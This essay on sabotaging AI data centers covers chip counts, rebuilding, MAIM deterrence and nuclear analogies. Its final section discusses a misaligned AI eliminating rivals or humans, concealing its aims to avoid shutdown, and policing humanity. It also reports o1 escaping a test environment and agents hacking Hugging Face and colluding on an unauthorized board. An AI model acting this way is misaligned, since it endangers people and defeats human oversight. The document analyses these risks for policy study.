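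One such setup can serve many people at once, because the chips can use each read of the weights from memory for a whole batch of conversations. Kimi K2 must keep all of its trillion weights in memory, but it uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so the chips do much less arithmetic than the model's size would suggest.

Figures that DeepSeek published in early 2025 show how many chips a popular AI service needs. Over one day, DeepSeek ran its models on an average of about 1,800 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The chips processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, or about 1.9 million output tokens a second. DeepSeek reported a speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, so that output is enough for roughly 90,000 conversations at once.

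At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the whole service drew about 2.5 megawatts, a little over 1 percent of the power needed for the example training run of 160,000 H100s. That is well below the 10 megawatts at which a data center becomes easy to recognize from above. DeepSeek's model used about 37 billion weights per token, slightly more than the trillion-weight Kimi K2, so a model like Kimi K2 should need a similar number of chips.

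A government would need about 20,000 chips and 28 megawatts to run a million copies at the same speed, day and night, as programmers, analysts or researchers. It could need several times more, because an AI system working on long tasks reads far more text than it writes.

How much an attacker can achieve once a model has been trained therefore depends on what its owner wants to use it for. A small group that wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon might need only one copy, and no attacker could find and bomb every pair of servers that might run it. A government that wants AI to do much of its scientific research needs tens of thousands of chips. If it loses most of them, it still has the model but can get only a fraction of the work done.

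The chips that run a model are a harder target than the chips that train one. During training, every site has to exchange large updates with the others. Copies of a finished model can run independently, and each needs only enough bandwidth to receive questions and send answers. The owner could divide 20,000 chips into 1,250 groups of 16 and put each group in a different building. This would be expensive and awkward to maintain, but an attacker who destroyed a hundred of the buildings would remove only 8 percent of the capacity.

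### Rebuilding an AI project

A developer that still has its model and staff after an attack mainly needs new hardware. Amazon's customers recovered because they could rent machines in other regions. A frontier developer could also rent some replacements, but it would need so many that it would probably have to buy most of them and find another building with enough power.

An American company might recover in months rather than years. Replacing 160,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $5 billion, or roughly 4 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The US government could probably persuade Nvidia's other customers to wait while Nvidia filled the order. xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, so a developer with a suitable building and priority from Nvidia might be back at full size in about half a year.

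A Chinese developer would have much more trouble replacing destroyed chips. It could not legally buy Nvidia's newest chips, and by the American estimate Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, none of them as good as Nvidia's best. One successful attack might therefore destroy more computing power than Huawei could replace in a year. Export controls and bombing would reinforce each other, just as the damage at Osirak and Bushehr lasted longer because foreign suppliers refused to return. Destroying the chip plants would set back everyone who depends on them by years.

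The developer could continue its research while rebuilding, because many experiments need only a small cluster. If better methods reduce the compute requirement sixfold a year, a developer that takes six months to rebuild would need only about 40 percent as many chips to train the same model in the same time. It would still lose ground to competitors, who could also use the new methods and would have kept their chips.

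The staff's practical skill would help too. Tajrishi said that no foreign country would share the technology, so his staff had taught themselves everything from arranging the servers to writing software for Persian, and they won't have to relearn most of that. In late November the university launched an AI center to help industry save energy (Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026)), so at least some of its AI work has continued. Within a day of the strike, according to Tajrishi, Iranians abroad were offering to help pay for rebuilding, and a company had offered air-handling equipment. Advanced chips will be harder to replace, because American rules bar companies from selling them to Iran.

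## When would a rival attack an AI program, and at what price?

Iran could not protect its AI platform from air strikes, and few people abroad depended on it. An attack on a leading AI developer would be far riskier. Most of the biggest AI data centers are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, and the data centers' owners serve customers worldwide. Some strategists still expect the two countries to threaten each other's AI projects with sabotage, and think the threat could help keep the peace.

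### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and expect to survive it. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

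Rivals mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons nobody else could counter. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its rivals too. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to act early.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists the steps of escalation: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with a mild measure gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

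In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the threat is believable because frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most AI companies have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it needs for the race. The argument about size is right for a single huge site, but it is weaker if the developer splits its training among smaller sites or finds methods that need fewer chips.

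Hendrycks and Khoja also say that critics take the comparison with MAD too literally. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project before it is finished, as Israel and the United States tried to do in Iran. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a stable standoff requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. But the bombing of Iran ended most inspections, and outsiders lost track of the uranium. A first attack on an AI project could likewise make a second attack harder to aim.

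### Is delay enough?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a believable threat would deter. A state loses its AI program whether it gives in or defies the threat and is attacked, so it may as well defy the threat.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a government values success at V, the project costs C, and rivals have a probability p of stopping it. If the government loses only the project's cost when it fails, the threat deters it only when

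p > 1 − C/V

If success is worth 100 times the cost, the saboteurs need a better than 99 percent chance of stopping the project. Now suppose that rivals who stop the project also inflict some further harm, K. The condition becomes

p > (V − C)/(V + K)

If K is as large as V, a chance of about 50 percent is enough to deter. This is roughly MIRI's argument. Sabotage alone probably can't guarantee failure, so the threat would have to include wider punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war. The calculation leaves out that leaders dislike big gambles, and this dislike would make deterrence easier. It also assumes that a government loses nothing by stopping, which is too optimistic if the government suspects its rival will carry on.

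MIRI's evidence suggests that sabotage only delays a project. Stuxnet damaged about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11 percent of the chips in a data center, a 90-day training run would take about 101 days on the rest. In two sets of tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly. The MIRI analyst who reports this had never seen players halt AI development, even with physical strikes, but admits that the sample is small.

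Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can help even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know how determined it was. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can agree on a more stable arrangement.

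A delay may be enough for that purpose. In 2025, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, put China about six months behind the United States. A six-month setback would have erased that lead. But the leader would start to pull ahead again once it recovered, so the saboteur would have to keep attacking.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security could make repeated covert attacks infeasible, leaving missiles as the only threat. Escalation, which is supposed to be gradual so that both sides have time to think, would then start near its most severe level.

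### What would trigger an attack?

Nuclear rivals can at least argue about a measurable quantity. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough 20 percent enriched uranium for a bomb, which analysts put at about 240 kilograms. Iran converted part of its stock into a form less convenient for further enrichment and stayed below the limit. Inspectors reported the size of the stock every few months, so both governments knew how close Iran was to the limit.

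But a measurable quantity isn't enough to predict exactly when an attack will come. Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent for four years before Israel and the United States bombed its plants. Both countries could track the enrichment level, but neither had publicly committed to act when it reached a certain point.

For AI, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest watching for an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research and development without human help. Thousands of such systems designing their own successors could get far ahead of everyone else's research. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals would clearly be justified in disrupting such a recursion.

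MIRI thinks this line would be very hard to monitor. AI systems take over research gradually, so there may be no day on which a rival can say the line was crossed. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem," because each step is too small to justify a war. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after its initial training. A foreign government would have to judge a program's progress and abilities by spying on it.

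MIRI also finds a circular argument in the plan. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a government can't convincingly threaten to punish something it can't detect without those inspections.

Nuclear inspectors have been able to settle such questions with physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned by treaty. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable test can show that an AI system is dangerous.

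The Modern War Institute at West Point gives an older example, the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test on paper filters, but some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more evidence. Superintelligence might arrive without leaving any physical evidence, and governments might take months to agree that it had arrived.

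Some critics fear that a recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

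This is a good argument for vague threats, but it raises a problem for MAIM. If a vague nuclear threat protects American power stations from sabotage, it may protect American data centers too. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy, in the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear posture review, as a reason to doubt that China would dare to attack.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Both are easier to observe than a model's capabilities. But governments would then have to treat an ordinary commercial activity as grounds for an attack, and give up some benefits of AI systems that were far from dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people now regard training a model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. A treaty could change that, but an announcement by one government is unlikely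 to.

### Does AI have a threshold at all?

Horowitz and Kahn argue in their AI Frontiers essay that a nuclear weapon has binary value, since a country either has one or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. They say AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, because a somewhat better version is somewhat more useful. If they are right, there is never a point in a rival's progress when waiting another month is clearly worse than attacking.

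A country's first nuclear test does not always end the risk of a preventive attack. China tested its first weapon in 1964, but the Soviet Union was still considering an attack on its nuclear sites five years later, because a handful of weapons that might not reach Moscow is a weak deterrent. Even so, a first test is a much clearer threshold than anything that has happened in AI.

Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article defends the idea. It argues that a country six months behind its rival can tolerate the gap if progress is steady, but if AI systems make research ten times faster in the leading country, six months there produces as much progress as five years did before. The technology would still improve continuously,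 but the balance between the two countries could change quickly enough to feel like a threshold.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that even such a lead would be decisive. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work, would not free its owner from fear of nuclear retaliation. A country can hide its missiles on submarines and trucks, use decoys, or disconnect its launch systems from outside networks. An attacker couldn't rehearse destroying all the missiles at once. Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a harbor.

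Fearon's argument applies better to conquest than to other ways of losing, since a country could keep its nuclear weapons and still fall permanently behind in wealth and conventional arms. But if governments accepted his view, they would have much less reason to start a war over a rival's AI project.

They might not accept it. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate the military power of AGI, although he recognizes that companies seeking investors have every reason to. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous part, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is dangerous because it encourages developers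 to cut corners. Kreps's suggestion also depends on openness, and countries that fear sabotage have good reasons to keep their programs secret.

### Civil and military uses

Even a government that was sure a rival had gone too far would have to choose what to attack. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think this choice is easier with nuclear technology because its civil and military uses are clearly separated, while those of AI are not. For example, an AI model that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

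Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna, objects in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the nuclear lines were not inherent in the technology. Most proliferation crises, Röhrlich says, have involved disagreement about where the line was. Governments negotiated the present limits at length and adopted the rules that states would accept, even where stricter ones might have worked better.

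Iran fits her description well. It has always claimed a right to enrich uranium for civilian purposes. The 2015 agreement allowed it to enrich to 3.67 percent, but American governments have at other times demanded that it not enrich at all. Physics explains why 90 percent uranium is alarming and 3.67 percent is much less so, but it doesn't determine how much a country should be allowed to enrich.

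So AI's lack of an agreed line today doesn't prove that nobody could draw one. But the technology itself made the nuclear negotiators' task somewhat easier. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies by how hard it is to tell their civil and military uses apart and how widely they have spread through the economy. Nuclear technology is used in only a small part of the economy, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Inspecting AI would reveal much more, as Daley also argues.

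Vaynman and Volpe think governments could deliberately create visible differences between military and civilian technology. In the 1960s the superpowers launched satellites and based long-range missiles in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Military AI could likewise run on separate hardware and isolated networks. This might help with an AI system built into a weapon, but it helps less with the problem MAIM is meant to solve, because a company that automates its research to make better commercial products could still end up with superintelligence.

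### Who pays for the damage?

Attackers could bomb nuclear weapon programs without cutting off the electricity supply. The reactor at Osirak generated no electricity, and neither did the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. In June 2025 Israel and the United States did not bomb Iran's working power station at Bushehr.

Nuclear plants provide only around 5 percent of the world's energy and about 9 percent of its electricity. Horowitz and Kahn say nuclear power provides less than 10 percent of the world's energy, a figure that fits its share of electricity.

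Data centers consume energy, so their importance can't be measured in the same way. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. But many other businesses depend on them. In October 2025 a technical fault in Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia disrupted banks, payment apps and government websites in the United States and Britain for much of a day. The drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf had similar effects a few months later.

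Most of those services run on ordinary servers, so an attacker might try to hit only AI chips. But by 2024, most AI compute was probably already running models for users. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. An attacker who wanted to spare these users would have to find a site that did only training, and even there the owner might have switched some of the chips to serving customers by the time of the attack.

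An attack on data centers would do considerable harm to civilians, but much of it would fall outside the attacking country, because the United States and China have fairly separate online economies. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and few Americans rely on Chinese data centers for anything essential. A Chinese attack on American data centers might hurt European customers more than Chinese ones. The attacker would still face sanctions, lost trade and angry neutral countries.

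The two countries have much more in common in their chip supply. TSMC's plants in Taiwan make most of the world's AI chips and the processors in many phones, cars and ordinary servers. In 2024 North American customers provided about 70 percent of TSMC's revenue and Chinese customers about 11 percent. China spent roughly $385 billion on imported chips that year, more than it spent on crude oil, and Taiwan was among its main suppliers.

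Destroying the Taiwanese plants would therefore hurt both countries, along with almost everyone else. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its annual output. The estimate covers the whole war, including lost trade and sanctions, but the loss of chips is a large part of the total.

The damage to AI in particular would fall more heavily on the United States. American developers get nearly all their best chips from Taiwan, whereas export controls already keep Chinese developers from buying many of them. The better those controls work, the less China's AI industry would lose if the plants stopped. The controls may therefore weaken one of Beijing's reasons to leave the plants alone. China would still lose chips for the rest of its economy, and that loss seems likely to matter more to its leaders.

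Sabotage by computer worm alone would avoid most of these drawbacks. It would also probably do much less damage, unless the worm spread to systems the attacker had meant to spare.

### Attacking a country with nuclear weapons

None of the governments whose nuclear programs were seriously bombed could respond with nuclear weapons. A rival that wants to stop the leading AI projects has to attack the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. Past cases give mixed evidence about how much such weapons protect a country.

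| Case | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Were the two sides already fighting? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | No | No | Israel bombed it |
| Israel and Syria's reactor, 2007 | No | No | Israel bombed it |
| United States and China's program, early 1960s | Not yet | No | Washington considered an attack but did not carry it out |
| Soviet Union and China's nuclear sites, 1969 | A few | Border clashes | Moscow asked how Washington would react, but did not attack |
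| Iraq and Israel's Dimona reactor, 1991 | Yes, though undeclared | Yes | Iraq fired missiles that missed |
| Ukraine and Russia's long-range bombers, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Ukraine destroyed or damaged several with smuggled drones |

No country has openly bombed the nuclear weapons program of a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime. Deterrence could explain this, but so could timing, since attacking a program achieves less once it has produced a bomb. Nuclear weapons didn't protect Dimona or the Russian bombers from attack in wartime, and neither Israel nor Russia responded with a nuclear strike. So a nuclear arsenal seems to discourage rivals from starting a conflict more than it limits what they attack once fighting begins.

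In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January. They have fought several times since the agreement, but neither is known to have broken it. Governments could easily list their AI data centers in the same way, but those that wanted to keep the option of sabotage would be unlikely to sign such an agreement.

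In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller expects a nuclear arsenal to deter a large attack on data centers much more than a small one. Disabling the whole American AI industry would take many missiles, and the United States would know who had fired them. A limited cyberattack carries little risk of a nuclear response, especially if the attacker can hide its role. But an attack small enough to hide may also be too small to delay AI development much, and one large enough to cause a longer delay might start a nuclear war.

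Hendrycks and Khoja think concealment is no problem for MAIM, because fear of losing a project can deter a developer even if nobody learns who the saboteur was. This seems right about the threat to the project, but a country that can't tell who attacked it may blame the wrong rival or mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage.

Threatening to destroy the attacker's own AI projects may not help the defender much either. Mueller observes that a country losing the race might happily give up its own project to destroy a better one. The defender would then have to threaten something the attacker values more, and make the threat credible.

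Mueller also does not assume that China would want to attack. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work and then copy it. They would then need spies more than missiles, and would want the American projects to keep running.

### When the target is a company

Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programs, but private companies lead in AI. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. A threat to sabotage an AI project therefore puts pressure on a government that may not fully control it.

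The government may not want to control the company, either. MIRI suggests that officials might let a company race toward superintelligence because they fear their country would lose its lead if they interfered. A rival could easily see this as a deliberate national effort. Klyman and Piliero see a possible remedy in the Outer Space Treaty, which holds each country responsible for what its companies do in space. The same rule for AI would give governments a reason to restrain their companies, but it would also give rivals clearer grounds for blaming the government.

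Private companies are in some ways easier to watch than a secret weapons program, because they announce new models, seek investors and publish some of their research. Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial incentives to keep most breakthroughs fairly visible. But a company that feared sabotage might publish less, and a government could hide military work behind a commercial project.

Companies also build abroad, where their own government's protection is less certain. Iran attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf, which were American property in countries without nuclear weapons. Iran was already at war with the United States, so the attack doesn't show what a rival would do in peacetime. As American companies put more of their AI chips overseas, a rival will have more targets it can hit without attacking American territory.

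Analysts also disagree about how heavily those sites should be protected. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to discourage attacks by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favors resilience, together with mutual restraint, over threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want rivals to avoid hardening their projects too much, because each side's confidence depends on being able to stop the other.

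Either plan would need the companies' cooperation. Spare data centers and stronger defenses cost money that a company could spend on training, and Mueller expects private owners to resist unless they see a need. Persuading them to stay vulnerable for international stability would probably be harder. They already face criminals and foreign spies, and their customers and insurers would expect them to fix known weaknesses.

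## What would change if the party denying AI to others were itself an AI?

Governments hesitate to attack a rival's data centers because they fear retaliation, lost trade and angry allies. A misaligned AI trying to stop people from building other AIs might not be deterred by all of these. But it would run on the same kind of chips it was trying to keep from everyone else, a problem no government has had when trying to stop a nuclear program. No AI is known to have attempted this, and the reasons to expect it are almost entirely arguments about how a very capable AI would behave.

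### Why an AI might want to prevent rivals

The argument starts from the claim that an AI with almost any ambitious goal will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told Yascha Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that training AIs on hard problems teaches them general habits, such as acquiring computing power and getting around obstacles. His evidence is a 2024 hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files from several servers, one of which the testers had accidentally left off. The model got out of its test environment, started the server and got the file from it. The model was still doing the task its testers had set and had no competitor, so the test is weak evidence about how an AI would treat a rival.

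Soares extends the argument to rivals in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might have different goals. Even if people alone were no match for the first one, the second could be a match for it. An AI that cared nothing about people would therefore still have a reason to stop them from building more. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, use the same argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*.

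An AI worried only about competition could leave people alive and take away their means of building another AI. Soares thinks it would find killing them easier than monitoring people who were trying to evade it. ForkLog's *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats* reports that Yudkowsky thinks people might also die as collateral damage while an AI pursued something else. Soares likewise told Spencer Greenberg, in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), that we would "die as a side effect."

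An AI that denied AI to others could become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a "singleton," a single agency that makes the world's most important decisions, with no rival able to challenge it. In one of his scenarios, an AI secretly gains enough power and then eliminates humans and any automated systems that could intelligently oppose it. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* says the world would first have to survive "first strike instabilities," in which each side has a reason to attack before the other does.

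A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls the book's thesis unproven. The review raises the questions of how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. An AI's motive to prevent rivals depends mainly on how hard alignment is, but an AI could have that motive and still fail to prevent them.

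### Would it make a deal instead?

An AI might prefer to bargain with a rival, because fighting destroys things that both of them want. Suppose it would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the resources at stake. By fighting, it can expect p(1 − d), and its rival can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both would do better with a deal that gives the first AI a share s, provided that

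p(1 − d) < s < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

Suppose the stronger AI has a 70 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of what the two AIs are fighting over. Any deal that gives the stronger AI between 56 and 76 percent of the total is then better for both. Fearon used this reasoning in 1995 to ask why states go to war. Two of his answers are that they misjudge each other's strength, and that they can't trust each other to keep a deal once the balance of power shifts. AIs might solve the trust problem by jointly building a successor that pursues both sets of goals in agreed proportions. Nobody knows whether each AI could verify that the successor matched the agreement.

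A deal between AIs might not help people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* warns that if people try to keep several AIs in check by playing them off against each other, the AIs could join forces instead. Such an alliance might need only a few members. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each have a million copies of a few leading AIs, about ten minds will decide almost everything. Ten AIs that had settled their differences would still have a reason to prevent an eleventh, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

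Bargaining also requires a rival that already exists. An AI with a long lead could stop people from building a rival, and would then not have to share anything. Mowshowitz observes that the extinction scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on such a lead, and that it would look different if other AIs were about as capable.

Limited evidence suggests that AI systems can cooperate without permission. In 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack and that the agents exchanged messages on an unauthorized board. The software engineer Sean Goedecke quotes one agent weighing whether to "help peer" when its own task would not benefit. He also notes that the instructions AI agents write for their subordinates can be brutal. METR thought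 the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, so the incident doesn't show that AIs with conflicting goals would make peace.

An AI might trade with people, too. *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is better than humans at everything. If it is short of compute, using chips to control robots leaves fewer for finding primes, so it might gain by paying people to do the robots' work. Soares replies that a capable enough AI could replace people with better trading partners. Even if he is wrong, an AI could hire people as electricians and still forbid them to train models.

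### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the best-known illustration of how much it would take to deny AI to everyone: "burn all GPUs," meaning every graphics processor in the world. He had in mind an AI under human direction. In his view, two years after one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to do the same, so the first developer must do more than be careful. It would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act," a single action big enough to stop all the others.

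Yudkowsky says he does not advocate burning GPUs. He calls the example "a mild overestimate" of the power required, and thinks an AI that had to hunt down every processor would be needlessly difficult to align. He chose it because he expects every act that would work to remain politically unacceptable. This leaves readers to guess what he would want an AI to do. But the example supports his main point, that any AI strong enough to stop everyone else could also kill a great many people.

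A misaligned AI trying to prevent rivals would face a similar task, and destroying the existing chips would not be enough. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated, surviving chip plants working at their 2026 pace would replace them all in about 17 months. Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks an agreement among large developers to hold back would only postpone the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

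### Political and physical obstacles

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it could have tried to keep its monopoly by force. Some prominent Americans wanted a preventive war. Goedecke quotes a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union, which had been their ally until 1945. Defeating it would have required another huge war, and the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and knew little about where the Soviet nuclear sites were.

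Bostrom uses this period to ask whether a party with a decisive lead would use it. He thinks human leaders hold back partly because few people would stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and partly because they have to worry that their own allies will turn on them. An AI with open-ended goals might accept the gamble, and it might trust its copies to share those goals. This is speculation, since nobody has built such an AI.

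| Obstacle | How it limits a state | Would it limit a misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Political: allies and suppliers | They may refuse to cooperate | Only while the AI depends on them |
| Political: law and public opinion | Leaders can lose office or support | Only through the people it works with |
| Political: economic loss | An attack hurts the state's own economy | Only if it loses chips, power or other supplies it needs |
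| Physical: chips already sold | Millions are spread around the world | Yes |
| Physical: copies of model weights | They survive the loss of a data center | Yes |
| Physical: human knowledge | Engineers can rebuild | Yes, while they are alive and free to work |
| Physical: falling compute needs | Smaller sites become sufficient | Yes |

A very capable AI might deal with the physical obstacles better than a state could, for example by finding hidden sites faster, but it couldn't remove them through negotiation.

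The political obstacles would also still matter somewhat as long as the AI had to act through people, because its power company could disconnect it and its owner could shut it down. *Foyle's Shortform* reproduces interview remarks, apparently by Yudkowsky, predicting that an AI in human data centers would avoid any behavior that made people switch it off. Trying to deny AI to everyone else would be such behavior, so the AI would have to conceal the attempt or wait until it could protect itself.

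### The AI needs the chips too

AI Impacts objects that Yudkowsky's scenario, in which everyone on Earth drops dead in the same second, shows how humans could lose but not how the AI would win, because people run the power grid and the chip supply chain. AI Impacts estimates that graphics processors last five to seven years. Since most of the world's AI computing power is new, much of it might still work in 2031 even if nobody made another chip. Power stations need fuel and repairs much sooner, although a grid that served only data centers would need far fewer stations.

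The AI could escape this dependence if it had its own industry, but no AI has anything close to that today. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as systems with enough of their own factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain themselves and expand even if a plague killed everyone. Yudkowsky, in the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session for the Bankless podcast, expects an AI to want its own physical infrastructure because human hands are slow.

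Destroying chips would also weaken the AI that did it, because it would need them to run copies of itself. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI no smarter than people could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in population and resources. DeepSeek's published figures imply about 50 simultaneous conversations per chip. At that rate, the nearly 50 million H100-equivalents that may exist at the end of 2026 could run about 2.5 billion copies of a similar model, though considerably fewer if the copies did long, difficult tasks.

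An AI denying AI to others would have to seize chips and guard them, because it would need chips to run. The nuclear record contains no case like this. Israel could bomb Osirak and the United States could bomb Natanz without damaging anything they relied on.

A misaligned AI would have to defend large data centers, power stations and chip plants, most of them in known locations within missile range. Because so few companies make advanced chips, governments could cut off new supplies by destroying a small number of sites, though this would be ruinous for them too. A government that would never sacrifice Taiwan's chip plants to slow a human rival might do it to stop an AI takeover, if it understood in time what was happening. Mowshowitz counts people's failure to notice and respond together as one of the hard steps in the book's scenario.

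An AI could avoid attack by hiding on a pair of servers, but it could hardly police the rest of the world from there.

### A single blow or permanent policing

If an AI destroyed every chip outside its control and the plants that could make more, people might need a decade or more to restore the most advanced production, judging by China's effort to build its own EUV machine. They could make cruder chips much sooner, and better training methods would gradually make those chips sufficient. The AI would have to keep searching for smaller and smaller projects, much as inspectors and air patrols kept watch on Iraq for years after 1991. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a ban run by people would need similar persistence. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for real monitoring and enforcement because some governments might defy a ban.

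An AI that was already far ahead might need only a small share of its resources to police humans permanently. In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep humans from causing it serious trouble with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter thinks it could assign several superintelligent police officers to every person. If they are right, even a slight preference for keeping people alive could justify the resources needed to watch them. Christiano thinks an AI is more likely to kill people if it is too weak to be sure of controlling them, or if it is at war with another AI and can't spare the time or resources.

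These estimates assume an AI with its own industrial base. An AI that still relied on human industry would have to leave chip engineers and data center staff at work, and they are among the people best able to build a rival. It could replace them with robots first, but people could still notice and stop it while it built the robots and their factories.
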